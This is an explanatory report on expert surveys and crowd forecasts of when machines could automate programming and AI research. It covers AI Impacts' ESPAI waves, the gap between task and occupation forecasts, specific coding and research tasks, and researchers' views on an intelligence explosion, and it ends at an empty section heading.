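# Surveys and crowd forecasts on automating AI research and software engineering

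## Who is asked about automating AI research and programming, and what exactly are they asked?

Since 2016, several organisations have asked people to estimate when machines will be able to do the work of a computer programmer or an AI researcher. The two jobs overlap, because AI researchers develop and test new methods for building AI systems largely by writing and running code. Newspapers and policy documents tend to shorten the estimates to a line such as "experts expect this by that year", which leaves out who answered and what they were asked. A small change in the question can move the estimated date by decades.

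AI research gets particular attention because AI systems that do it well could help produce better AI systems, which would then do still more of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think machines may well take over AI research and development before most other work, because the work happens mostly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies that would profit know the work intimately. Some of these researchers work for two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have firsthand knowledge of the work and a stake in it.

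### The people who answer

The longest series of answers comes from researchers who publish on AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four waves of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). 352 researchers took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew its sample from people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, mostly conferences. The organisers emailed the 20,066 whose addresses they could find. About 8% of the messages bounced, and 15% of the people at the remaining 18,459 addresses answered at least one question. Company scientists who publish can be sampled this way as easily as professors, but anyone whose employer kept all their work secret that year would be left out.

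People answer the survey partly because AI Impacts pays them $50. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two groups of 1,003 people, offered money to only one of them, and decided to pay everyone after comparing the response rates. The payment is the same for careful and careless answers, and AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so nobody builds up a personal record of good or bad forecasts.

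The 85% who did not reply are a real concern because they might have answered differently. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. AI Impacts compared senior and junior respondents' views on whether advanced AI might turn out extremely badly, and found little difference. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was not about dates, and it can't show how those who did not reply would have answered.

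In a recruited panel, the organiser picks the members, usually pays them, and comes back to them with new rounds of questions. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict. Its members include AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on subjects other than AI. An organiser can score the whole panel on questions that come due within a year or two, but can't yet score forecasts of a milestone that most members place decades away.

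Open forecasting platforms don't select their forecasters. Anyone with an account on Metaculus, the most important platform for this topic, can enter a probability or a date and change it at any time. Most people take part out of interest and for standing among other forecasters, and there is sometimes prize money. Metaculus scores its users once a question closes and the answer is known, and combines their current forecasts into a running aggregate called the community prediction.

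Scoring forecasts requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how a question is settled. Question writers therefore tend to choose events a referee can check, such as a published test result, rather than claims like "machines can do a programmer's job", which are much harder to check. As a result, scoreable questions often cover something narrower than what readers wanted to know.

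The remaining group is working developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polls developers every year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites its 2025 finding that 47% of developers used AI tools daily. Respondents to such a poll are answering about their own jobs, so they know the work in detail and have an obvious interest in the answer, and no one scores their responses. The questions are more often about present habits and worries than about the probability of something happening by a given date.

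Some worker surveys also ask for forecasts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The median answer for the change in speed was 3 times, and METR had expected this figure to be higher than the change in value. METR also lists tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. The obvious way to check the 2027 forecast will be to ask people again how productive they feel, which would also be a self-report.

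### A date with a probability attached

Most of these forecasts are reported as a 50% year, the year by which a person or group thinks there is an even chance that a milestone will have been reached. Readers can easily mistake this for the year the forecasters think it will happen. As an example, suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, are considering the same programming milestone.

| By the end of | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
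|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 95% | 70% |

The numbers are cumulative, so they can only rise over time. Ana and Ben both have a 50% year of 2040, but the rest of their forecasts differ widely. Ana puts 40 percentage points on the decade before 2040, while Ben puts 15. Ben sees a fair chance that the milestone is very close, but also a 30% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. The gap between Ana's 10% and Ben's 35% by 2030 matters a lot to someone planning for the next four years, and the 50% year doesn't show it.

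ESPAI respondents give three points on such a curve. Half are asked in how many years they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event (the fixed-probabilities questions). The other half are asked how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years questions). If someone in the fixed-years group answers 20%, 40% and 70%, her 50% point lies somewhere between 20 and 40 years out, and the analysts have to fit a curve to find it before they combine her answer with everyone else's.

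### Feasibility, adoption and employment

"Machines will automate programmers" can mean at least three things: that machines could do the job (feasibility), that employers use machines for it (adoption), or that fewer people hold the job (employment).

If a machine could do everything that a payroll software firm's programmers do, for less money, automating their work would be feasible from the day the machine appeared. The firm might still take three years to adopt it, because its auditors want a named human to sign off changes and nobody trusts a new machine with twenty-year-old tax code. After adopting it, the firm might dismiss most of its programmers, or cheap software might bring in so many orders that it keeps them all on to deal with customers.

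The stages also do not have to come in that order. Employers can adopt tools that do only part of a job, and they can stop hiring because they expect a future machine to do the work.

Much of the published evidence concerns adoption, including the Stack Overflow figure and Alphabet's statement, also cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Neither number shows whether a machine could do the whole job, or how many programmers Google will employ in five years. Chan and colleagues propose measuring capability, use and staffing separately, through tests of what AI systems can do, surveys and time records of how staff use them, and a count of researchers. They also warn that it is unclear how directly good test results translate into higher productivity within an organisation's existing ways of working.

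### Tasks and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a result, such as fixing a bug, and an occupation is all the tasks that one person is paid to do. A programmer's 40-hour week might consist of 14 hours writing new code, 8 debugging, 6 reviewing colleagues' changes, 7 working out with customers what they need, 3 dealing with a system that broke overnight, and 2 teaching a new hire.

Suppose machines learn to do the writing, bug-hunting and reviewing, which take up 28 hours, or 70% of the week. A survey respondent could truthfully call each of those tasks automated, but the occupation would still need a person. The remaining 12 hours would probably change too, since somebody may have to check the machines' output, and checking could become a large part of the job.

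Chan and colleagues similarly split AI research into choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results. They note that current tests of AI systems focus mainly on software engineering and much less on generating ideas or deciding which are worth pursuing. When a forecaster hears that AI does well on research tests, those results may therefore mostly reflect its coding ability.

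### ESPAI's two broadest milestones

ESPAI includes one very broad question about tasks and another about occupations, and AI Impacts puts them to different respondents. Of the 2,778 people who took the survey in 2023, 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

The task milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption. It also tells them to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

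The occupation milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. AI Impacts defines it as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the work better and at lower cost than people.

These definitions are demanding. A machine that matches a good programmer at the same price doesn't meet them, because it has to be both better and cheaper. "Unaided" excludes AI assistants that work with a programmer, even if they help the programmer get ten times as much done. "Every task" and "any occupation" include physical work such as surgery and plumbing, so machines could write all software before HLMI exists. It is therefore a mistake to quote an HLMI date as the date for automated programming.

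The feasibility condition is also easy to miss. ESPAI's definition of full automation of labor requires only that the machines could be built, even if no employer ever buys them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and human researchers revised, explicitly separates technical capability from deployment and from wider social change. Yet its summary describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

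ESPAI's narrower questions bear more directly on programming and AI research. AI Impacts asks about particular occupations, including AI researcher, and in 2023 it also asked about 39 separate tasks, one of which was building a payment-processing website autonomously (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The survey counts a task as feasible if a lab with ample money and staff could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, so a respondent can call a task feasible before any machine has done it. Each person saw only four of the tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates.

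### AI in coding and research in late 2026

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase by November 2026, by the company's own count. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds that people at such companies still set the higher-level direction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that part of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*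 (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

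## When do AI researchers expect their own occupation to be automatable?

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked some of ESPAI's respondents when machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents expect this to take far longer than automating truck driving or shop work. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the expected date moved about two decades earlier, more than twice as far as for any other job AI Impacts named.

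### Who gets the question

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 waves went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The 2022 wave went to only a random half of this group because another survey was using the same pool. The 2023 wave dropped that restriction and added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

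Surveying a wider pool of researchers can shift the average answer even if nobody has changed their mind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like the other respondents.

AI Impacts released the December 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered about 21 months before the results were released, so they had not seen any of the AI systems of 2025 or 2026.

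Nobody answers the whole survey. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so that the survey can cover more topics without taking each person longer. The questions about occupations go to a little over a quarter of respondents. The last of these questions was answered by 97 people in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. Because the selection is random, the smaller group is a fair sample of all respondents, but its estimates are noisier, and the 2016 estimate for AI researchers comes from only about a hundred people.

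Each person answers either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout the survey. For occupations, the fixed-years questions cover the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Only the HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in an early wave that AI Impacts has kept so that the waves stay comparable.

Respondents in the occupations group first estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher will become automatable, using the same feasibility standard as for full automation of labor. They then name a job they think will be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that will happen. Finally, they estimate a date for full automation of labor.

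### The dates for the four jobs

The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the 2016 survey's dates for truck driving, retail and surgery, but not for AI researchers. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues shows the 50% year for each job as a dot on a chart and doesn't state the year for AI researcher in the text. The last two columns of the table come from the preprint's statistical test of how much the answers changed between those two surveys. The comparison with 2016 comes from the preprint's journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025.

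| Occupation | 50% year in the 2016 wave | 2022 and 2023 dates compared with 2016 | Fall in the expected wait, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval for that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Later | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | – | Earlier | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |

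The falls in the table use only the fixed-probabilities answers. Each fall is the difference between two trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. An ordinary average would be useless here because AI Impacts records answers of "never" as 100 million years.

With the fixed-years answers included, the forecasts for all four jobs moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, even the one for truck driver. The preprint's chart sorts the milestones by how far they moved on this combined measure, and AI researcher falls between HLMI, which moved 13 years, and full automation of labor, which moved 48. So the combined forecast for AI researcher moved earlier by between 13 and 48 years.

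Grace and colleagues ran this test on 39 milestones, so a few results should look significant by chance. The surgeon result (p = 0.04) could easily be one of them. The AI researcher result (p = 0.007) is less likely to be, since chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in only about a quarter of sets of 39 tests.

The dates for full automation of labor also put a loose upper limit on the date for AI researcher, because a consistent respondent can't expect every occupation to be automatable before AI research is. The group's 50% year for AI researcher should therefore be no later than 2116 in the 2023 wave, or 2098 in the December 2024 wave, based on the figure Portfolio reports. But people often answer inconsistently, so this limit may not hold. The chart narrows the range a little, since it shows truck driver and retail salesperson on a scale that ends around 2035, and surgeon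 and AI researcher on one that runs to about 2150.

Respondents also disagreed more about their own job than about the others. The same people gave dates for all four occupations, but the confidence interval spans 26 years for AI researcher and five for truck driver. About one in ten of those who saw the AI researcher question in its fixed-probabilities form skipped it, compared with an average of 4% across questions, making it the most skipped ordinary question of the 2023 survey.

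Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons to become automatable later than the 2016 respondents had, and AI researchers sooner. They still placed AI researchers well after truck drivers and salespeople, but the gap had already narrowed by 2022 as the forecasts moved toward each other, and the large drop in 2023 narrowed it again.

### No date for programmers

AI Impacts named the same four jobs in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and neither "programmer" nor "software engineer" was among them. It describes its questions as almost identical from wave to wave, so the December 2024 survey very probably named the same four.

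ESPAI's only questions about programming are about specific tasks, such as writing simple sorting code in Python or patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project. If an article cites ESPAI for a date when machines could replace programmers, the writer has probably taken the date from a different question.

The date a respondent gives for automating AI researchers is a poor substitute for a forecast about programmers. Someone could expect machines to write all research code by 2030 but not to replace AI researchers until 2080, because she thinks people will be better at choosing what to study until then.

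### Why put their own job so late?

The simplest explanation is that AI researchers know how hard their work is. Outsiders mostly see code and published papers, but researchers also have to decide which ideas to test and work out why a result looks wrong. Their answers about tasks fit this explanation. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to do most of the 39 tasks within ten years, but thought it would take 19 years before they could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. They expected publishable mathematics to take even longer, at 22 years, which vanity about their own field wouldn't explain.

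It is still fair to suspect that self-regard influences AI researchers' forecasts about their own occupation, and their answers about which jobs will become automatable last give some evidence on this. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents named in 2023 into the families used by O*NET, a US government database of occupations. "Computer and Mathematical", which covers programmers and statisticians as well as computer scientists, came first with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science had 77, healthcare practitioners 56, management 49, and arts and media 39.

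Respondents named their own field most often, but 221 of the 312 answers in those five families named other fields. Question order may also have affected the answers. Respondents had just given dates for AI researchers and surgeons, which could have brought both jobs to mind. But they had also just thought about truck drivers and salespeople, and neither job's family made the top five.

ESPAI surveys only AI researchers, so it can't show whether people in other occupations, such as surgeons and truck drivers, also expect their own work to be automated last. If they did, there would be good reason to discount AI researchers' forecasts about AI research.

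Some respondents may also think of AI researchers as the people who automate everyone else's work, which would make theirs almost by definition the last job to be automated. AI Impacts' definition doesn't require this order. If a machine could do AI research better and more cheaply than people, but no robot could yet rewire a house, AI researcher would be automatable before electrician. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly think AI research may be automated before most other work.

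The size of the changes suggests that many respondents connect their own job with the end of the automation process. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait fell by 22 years for AI researcher, by 32 for the job each person had named as among the last, and by 38 for full automation of labor, but by only six for surgeon. This is weak evidence, because a date 80 years away can shift by more years than one 20 years away, and the 32-year estimate is very imprecise (the interval runs from 5 to 59 years).

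Respondents may also have estimated when employers would allow automation, rather than when machines could do the work. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people answer the question on full automation of labor this way despite the instructions, and people could do the same when asked about a single job. A researcher who can't imagine her university letting a machine run its laboratory might add decades to her forecast for that reason alone.

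Researchers' knowledge of their own work is the best supported of these explanations, because the answers about writing papers also support it, and those questions didn't ask about anyone's job. The other explanations could also be true. A researcher could be right that her work is hard and still add twenty years out of pride or a loose reading of the question, and the published averages don't separate these effects.

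### What if machines did the research?

AI Impacts also asks some respondents to suppose that HLMI already exists and to rate how likely an argument for what is usually called an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

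In 2022, 54% of respondents rated it "about even chance" or higher, and Grace and colleagues report that a majority did so in 2016 and 2023 as well. The median answer in all three surveys was "about even chance", defined as 41% to 60%. Between 232 and 386 people answered the question each time.

That majority includes everyone who chose the middle option, which covers people who think the argument is only 45% likely to be right. The median also falls in the middle option, so at most half of the respondents rated the argument above 60%. It would therefore be wrong to say that most AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, or that most think it's far-fetched.

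Two related questions ask what the world would look like 2 and 30 years after HLMI.

| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

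The typical respondent thus considers a sudden takeoff unlikely but expects a dramatic speed-up eventually. A 20% chance after two years is consistent with an even chance that the argument is right, because the argument allows up to five years and assumes that AI systems are actually doing nearly all of the research. HLMI requires only that they be able to do it, and companies and universities might take years to hand the work over, which would delay the speed-up.

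The argument is also about technology in general. A respondent could be confident that automated researchers would improve AI very quickly and still reject a tenfold speed-up overall, because new drugs need clinical trials and new factories take years to build. ESPAI has no separate question about a speed-up in AI research alone, so readers can't tell from a low rating which part of the argument the respondent doubts.

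These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, while the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher came much closer. The answer options for the main question are 20 points wide, so they could have hidden some change, but researchers seem to have changed their minds more about when machines could do their job than about what would follow.

Whether they accept the argument should also affect the order in which they expect jobs to become automatable. If they think automated research would speed up everything else tenfold, they should expect surgeons and electricians to become automatable soon after AI researchers, and a late date for AI research should make many of their other dates later too. If they reject the argument, they can treat AI research as one difficult job among many, which machines could master decades before or after surgery.

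## When do AI researchers expect machines to do particular coding and research tasks?

AI researchers expect machines to do some ordinary coding work within a few years and to produce a publishable machine learning paper in about two decades. They expect both to happen before machines can do an AI researcher's job. Six of the 39 tasks on ESPAI's 2023 list describe work that a programmer or an AI researcher might do.

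### The six tasks

| Task | What the machine has to do | Waves that asked | 50% year in the 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2028 or earlier |
| Payment website | From a set of specifications, "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", with "secure payment integration" and no further human input | 2023 | 2028 or earlier |
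| Fine-tuning | From a one-sentence instruction, "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" so that it scores better on a benchmark chosen beforehand | 2023 | 2028 or earlier |
| Security flaw | From a one-sentence instruction, "find and patch a security flaw" in open-source software that has more than 100,000 users | 2023 | 2033 or earlier |
| Replicating a paper | Take a study from a leading machine learning conference and "replicate the study without more input from humans", to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2023 | 2035 |
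| Writing a paper | From a one-sentence research question, "conduct a study that would inform the answer to that question" and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 2023 | 2042 |

Quicksort is a standard method for sorting a list, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The dates for the two tasks involving papers are calculated from 2023, using the 12 and 19 years that Grace and colleagues report. The limits for the Python and security tasks come from a chart that ranks the milestones by date. The Python task comes first, and the security task is the last one that respondents expected within ten years.

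Of the research tasks, fine-tuning has the easiest standard to meet. Any improvement on any benchmark counts, so running a standard script on suitable data could be enough. Replicating a paper can include such a run, but the machine may also have to work out details missing from the paper. Respondents expected replication at least seven years later than fine-tuning.

Mostly different people answered each question, though. Each person saw four of the 39 tasks, so if the tasks were assigned evenly, only about 20 people saw any given pair. The seven-year difference between replicating a paper and writing one is therefore a difference between the averages of two groups. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but their answers can still be inconsistent. The group asked about solving a famous open problem in mathematics gave 27 years, while the group asked about HLMI gave 24, even though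 HLMI includes every such task.

### How the task dates have moved

Five of the six tasks were new in 2023. ESPAI had asked since 2016 when an AI researcher's job would become automatable, but before 2023 it had not asked about any task from machine learning research. AI Impacts refined its new questions by testing them in interviews with computer science graduate students and others.

That leaves the Python task as the only one of the six with earlier forecasts to compare. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities version, the expected wait fell by 2.5 years between 2022 and 2023. The confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.7 years to a fall of 5.7, so the change could be noise. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but that probably didn't cause the fall, because Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for this task differed by only 0.4 years between respondents from the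 two original conferences and the rest.

Across the 32 tasks included in both waves, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, while the expected wait for automating the AI researcher's job fell by about 22 years. The task closest to research in both waves was proving publishable mathematical theorems, and its expected wait hardly changed. The interval for that change extends about seven years in either direction, well short of 22 years. Researchers seem to expect their own job to be automated much sooner than they did before, without a similar shift in their forecasts for the individual tasks. They may have changed their minds about machine learning research in particular, but the 2022 survey didn't include those tasks, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare.

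*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a separate survey, conducted in 2019, of researchers who publish at leading conferences such as NeurIPS. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also went back to people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Asking the same people twice makes it easier to detect changes of mind, because a difference between their answers can't come from having invited a different group.

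The survey by Zhang and colleagues is of limited use for dating specific coding and research tasks. The near-term milestones they give as examples are writing a bestselling novel and beating the best human players at a video game. Their broad milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", would cover most programming and research, because it requires machines collectively to be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. But a forecast date for that milestone can't be converted into a date for coding alone. It also can't be used interchangeably with ESPAI's date for HLMI, which is a more demanding standard.

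The 2023 dates may no longer represent what researchers think. Portfolio reports that respondents in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 group did. If the dates for particular tasks moved by a similar amount, some of those in the table are several years later than researchers would now give.

### When does a task count as done?

No one rules on whether a task in ESPAI has become feasible, and the survey's definition of "feasible" includes things that a leading lab could do within a year but hasn't done yet. If today's best system fails to build the payment website, someone can reply that a determined lab would fix the problem in six months, which is hard to disprove.

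The wording also doesn't specify how often the machine must succeed. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, but "routinely" doesn't appear in any of the six coding and research tasks. A machine that built a secure payment website once in fifty attempts might therefore count, though a business would want to know how often it failed.

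### Writing simple Python code

The Python task is the easiest of the six to check, and machines could already do it, on an ordinary reading of the task, before the 2023 respondents saw the question. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, could write a readable quicksort on request. AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016 on its list, whether or not it thought machines had already done them. It also fits each person's answers with a curve that starts at the survey date, so even a task that everyone thought machines could already do would get a date slightly in the future.

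According to Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing most of the company's code by late 2026. Code that has to run inside a large company's systems is much harder to write than a function that sorts a list, so on this reading the forecast of 2028 or earlier was right, and probably too cautious.

The task can also be read more strictly. The system is supposed to be given "only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort in action, but a modern language model has almost certainly seen many finished quicksort programs in its training data. If "only" applies to the training as well as the request, ChatGPT did not do the task, because it repeated a solution it had already seen instead of working the method out from the examples.

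Other items on the list give this reading some support. One describes a system that learns to sort long lists "without being given the form of the solution", and another involves translating speech in a new language, with training data from other languages explicitly allowed. These questions are partly about how much a machine can work out from limited material, a natural question in 2016. To meet the strict version, a lab would have to remove every sorting program from a model's training data and then show it the examples, which few labs have any commercial reason to do.

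Few respondents are likely to have read the question so closely. AI Impacts estimates that they spent a median of about 16 minutes on the entire survey, and most of them probably took this item to mean "can AI write simple code?" The strict version is a more interesting scientific question, but it has little bearing on whether machines can do a programmer's work.

### Researching and writing a machine learning paper

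Writing a paper is the hardest of the six tasks, and researchers give machines a 50% chance of doing it by 2042. Company figures from 2026 mostly concern much shorter work. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its agents complete just under half of their research tasks that take two to four hours, whereas a conference paper usually takes months.

An agent that does well on short tasks may still fail at a long one. Suppose a study consists of 40 short tasks, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The real odds should be better, because an agent can repeat an experiment that has gone wrong. But it has to notice the mistake first, and a subtle mistake early in a study can spoil everything after it.

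METR's doubts about how much AI at Anthropic could autonomously contribute to model training support the same conclusion, but they don't settle the question because METR was looking for highly significant contributions, a higher standard than ESPAI's. Many papers at leading conferences make no important difference to how anyone trains a frontier model, so a machine could write one and still fall short of METR's standard.

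People could disagree about whether even an accepted paper meets ESPAI's definition of the task. ESPAI allows a person to supply the research question in one sentence, but no further human input. Someone who rewrote the instructions after three failed attempts, or picked the best of twenty finished papers to submit, arguably did part of the research. The paper also only has to be good enough that it "could be accepted", and reviewers often disagree about the same submission. They usually judge only what the paper reports, so they might accept one whose experiments didn't run as described.

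A fairer test would use a large set of research questions written by people outside the project. The machine would get one attempt at each question, and reviewers would judge all of its papers alongside human ones without knowing which were which. If someone also checked the code, an acceptance rate close to the human rate would be hard to attribute to luck.

Some researchers use a method that gives much earlier dates than 2042. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans around METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The interviewee distrusts the figures from before 2024 because very short tasks are hard to time accurately, but sees a fairly clean trend since then, with the horizon at a 50% success rate doubling about every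 four months.

If the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% success keeps doubling every four months, it would grow from three hours to 384 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work, in 28 months. This is not a reliable date for machine-written papers, because the trend may not hold, a 50% success rate is low, and a good study needs judgement that timed tests may not capture. But someone who trusts the trend would find ESPAI's estimate of 19 years very slow.

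### What the list leaves out

The chart from the 2023 survey shows a later automation date for the AI researcher's job than for any of the 39 tasks, and so a date after 2050. A respondent can expect machines to do all the listed research tasks well before then without contradiction, because the list covers only part of the job.

The most obvious omission is choosing what to study, since in all the machine learning tasks a person has already decided what the machine should work on. A researcher with three promising ideas and enough computing time to test one properly has to guess which is most likely to work, whether it would matter if it did, and whether another group will get there first. A machine could write a good paper about whichever idea she gave it and still be unable to help her choose.

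Another interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named a milestone that does include this part of the work. An AI system would have to propose a new idea for post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training) and show that it works at a scale of 30 billion, presumably parameters. The interviewee also mentioned finding ways to make the initial training much more efficient, but expected such milestones to take longer because the feedback is slower. Testing sorting code takes seconds, while testing an idea about training large models may take weeks of expensive computing.

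The list covers judging results only indirectly. To write an acceptable paper, a machine would have to notice at least some of its own mistakes, such as trusting a model's high score when the test questions were in its training data. But it wouldn't have to decide whether to believe somebody else's surprising result, or whether to abandon a project after six months. None of the tasks involves running a research programme, which means dividing staff and computing time between projects and making sure they all progress.

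Problem choice probably can't explain the whole gap, however. ESPAI also asked about publishable mathematics, a task in which the machine must come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Respondents expected this to take 22 years, only three more than writing a machine learning paper from a given question. If they thought machines would learn to choose good problems decades after learning to solve them, they would probably have given a much later date for mathematics, though the comparison is loose because mathematics is a different field.

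The standard of performance also differs. The job counts as automatable only when machines can do it both better and more cheaply than people, but the paper only has to be good enough for a conference, at any cost a rich lab could afford. A system that spent $1 million on computing to produce one average paper would meet the standard for the task, but it would be nowhere near replacing a researcher, who might write several papers a year for less and whose best might be far better than average.

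## Why do questions about tasks and about whole occupations get answers decades apart?

Portfolio reports that researchers who took ESPAI in December 2024 gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042 (HLMI) and the same chance of being able to do every occupation by 2098 (full automation of labor), a gap of 56 years. The gap was more than 60 years in each of the three earlier waves, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

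The order of the dates makes little sense. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2042, so that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as taking blood, noticing that a patient is getting worse, calming a relative, and deciding which of these to do next. Machines that can do all of these tasks can do the job, which makes nursing fully automatable. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so full automation of labor has also arrived by 2042. If anything, it should arrive slightly earlier, because its definition requires only that the machines "could be built".

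The responsibility that comes with a job, such as a nurse's for her patients, doesn't seem to explain the gap. If carrying responsibility means doing something, such as checking a dose or answering for a mistake, it's another task, and HLMI covers it. If it means only that patients want a human to be responsible, respondents are supposed to ignore it under both definitions. Cost could explain some delay, because a hospital might need forty different machines to replace one nurse, and running all forty could cost more than her salary even if each did its own task cheaply. But solving that problem probably wouldn't take 56 years.

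### How AI Impacts puts the two questions

AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so the gap can arise without anyone contradicting themselves. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that one group had more optimists, especially four times in a row.

The two definitions are nearly identical, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The occupations group answers the question about full automation of labor after estimating dates for four named jobs and for a job that each person expects to be among the last automated.

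AI Impacts normally fits a curve to each person's answers and publishes the average of those curves, a method that might in principle have created the gap. The table shows the medians that Adamczewski (2024) calculated from the raw 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question in the 2023 wave | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for full automation of labor |
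|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The gap already appears in the raw answers. The median respondent asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about full automation of labor gave it a 10% chance within 50 years.

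The two sets of answers overlap, though. The middle 70% of answers range from 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, and from 20 to 200 years for a 50% chance of full automation of labor. So at least 15% of the people asked about occupations gave a date as early as the typical answer about tasks.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." According to Portfolio, they say much the same about the December 2024 results, but add that differences in definition and wording may partly explain the gap.

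### Disruption to science

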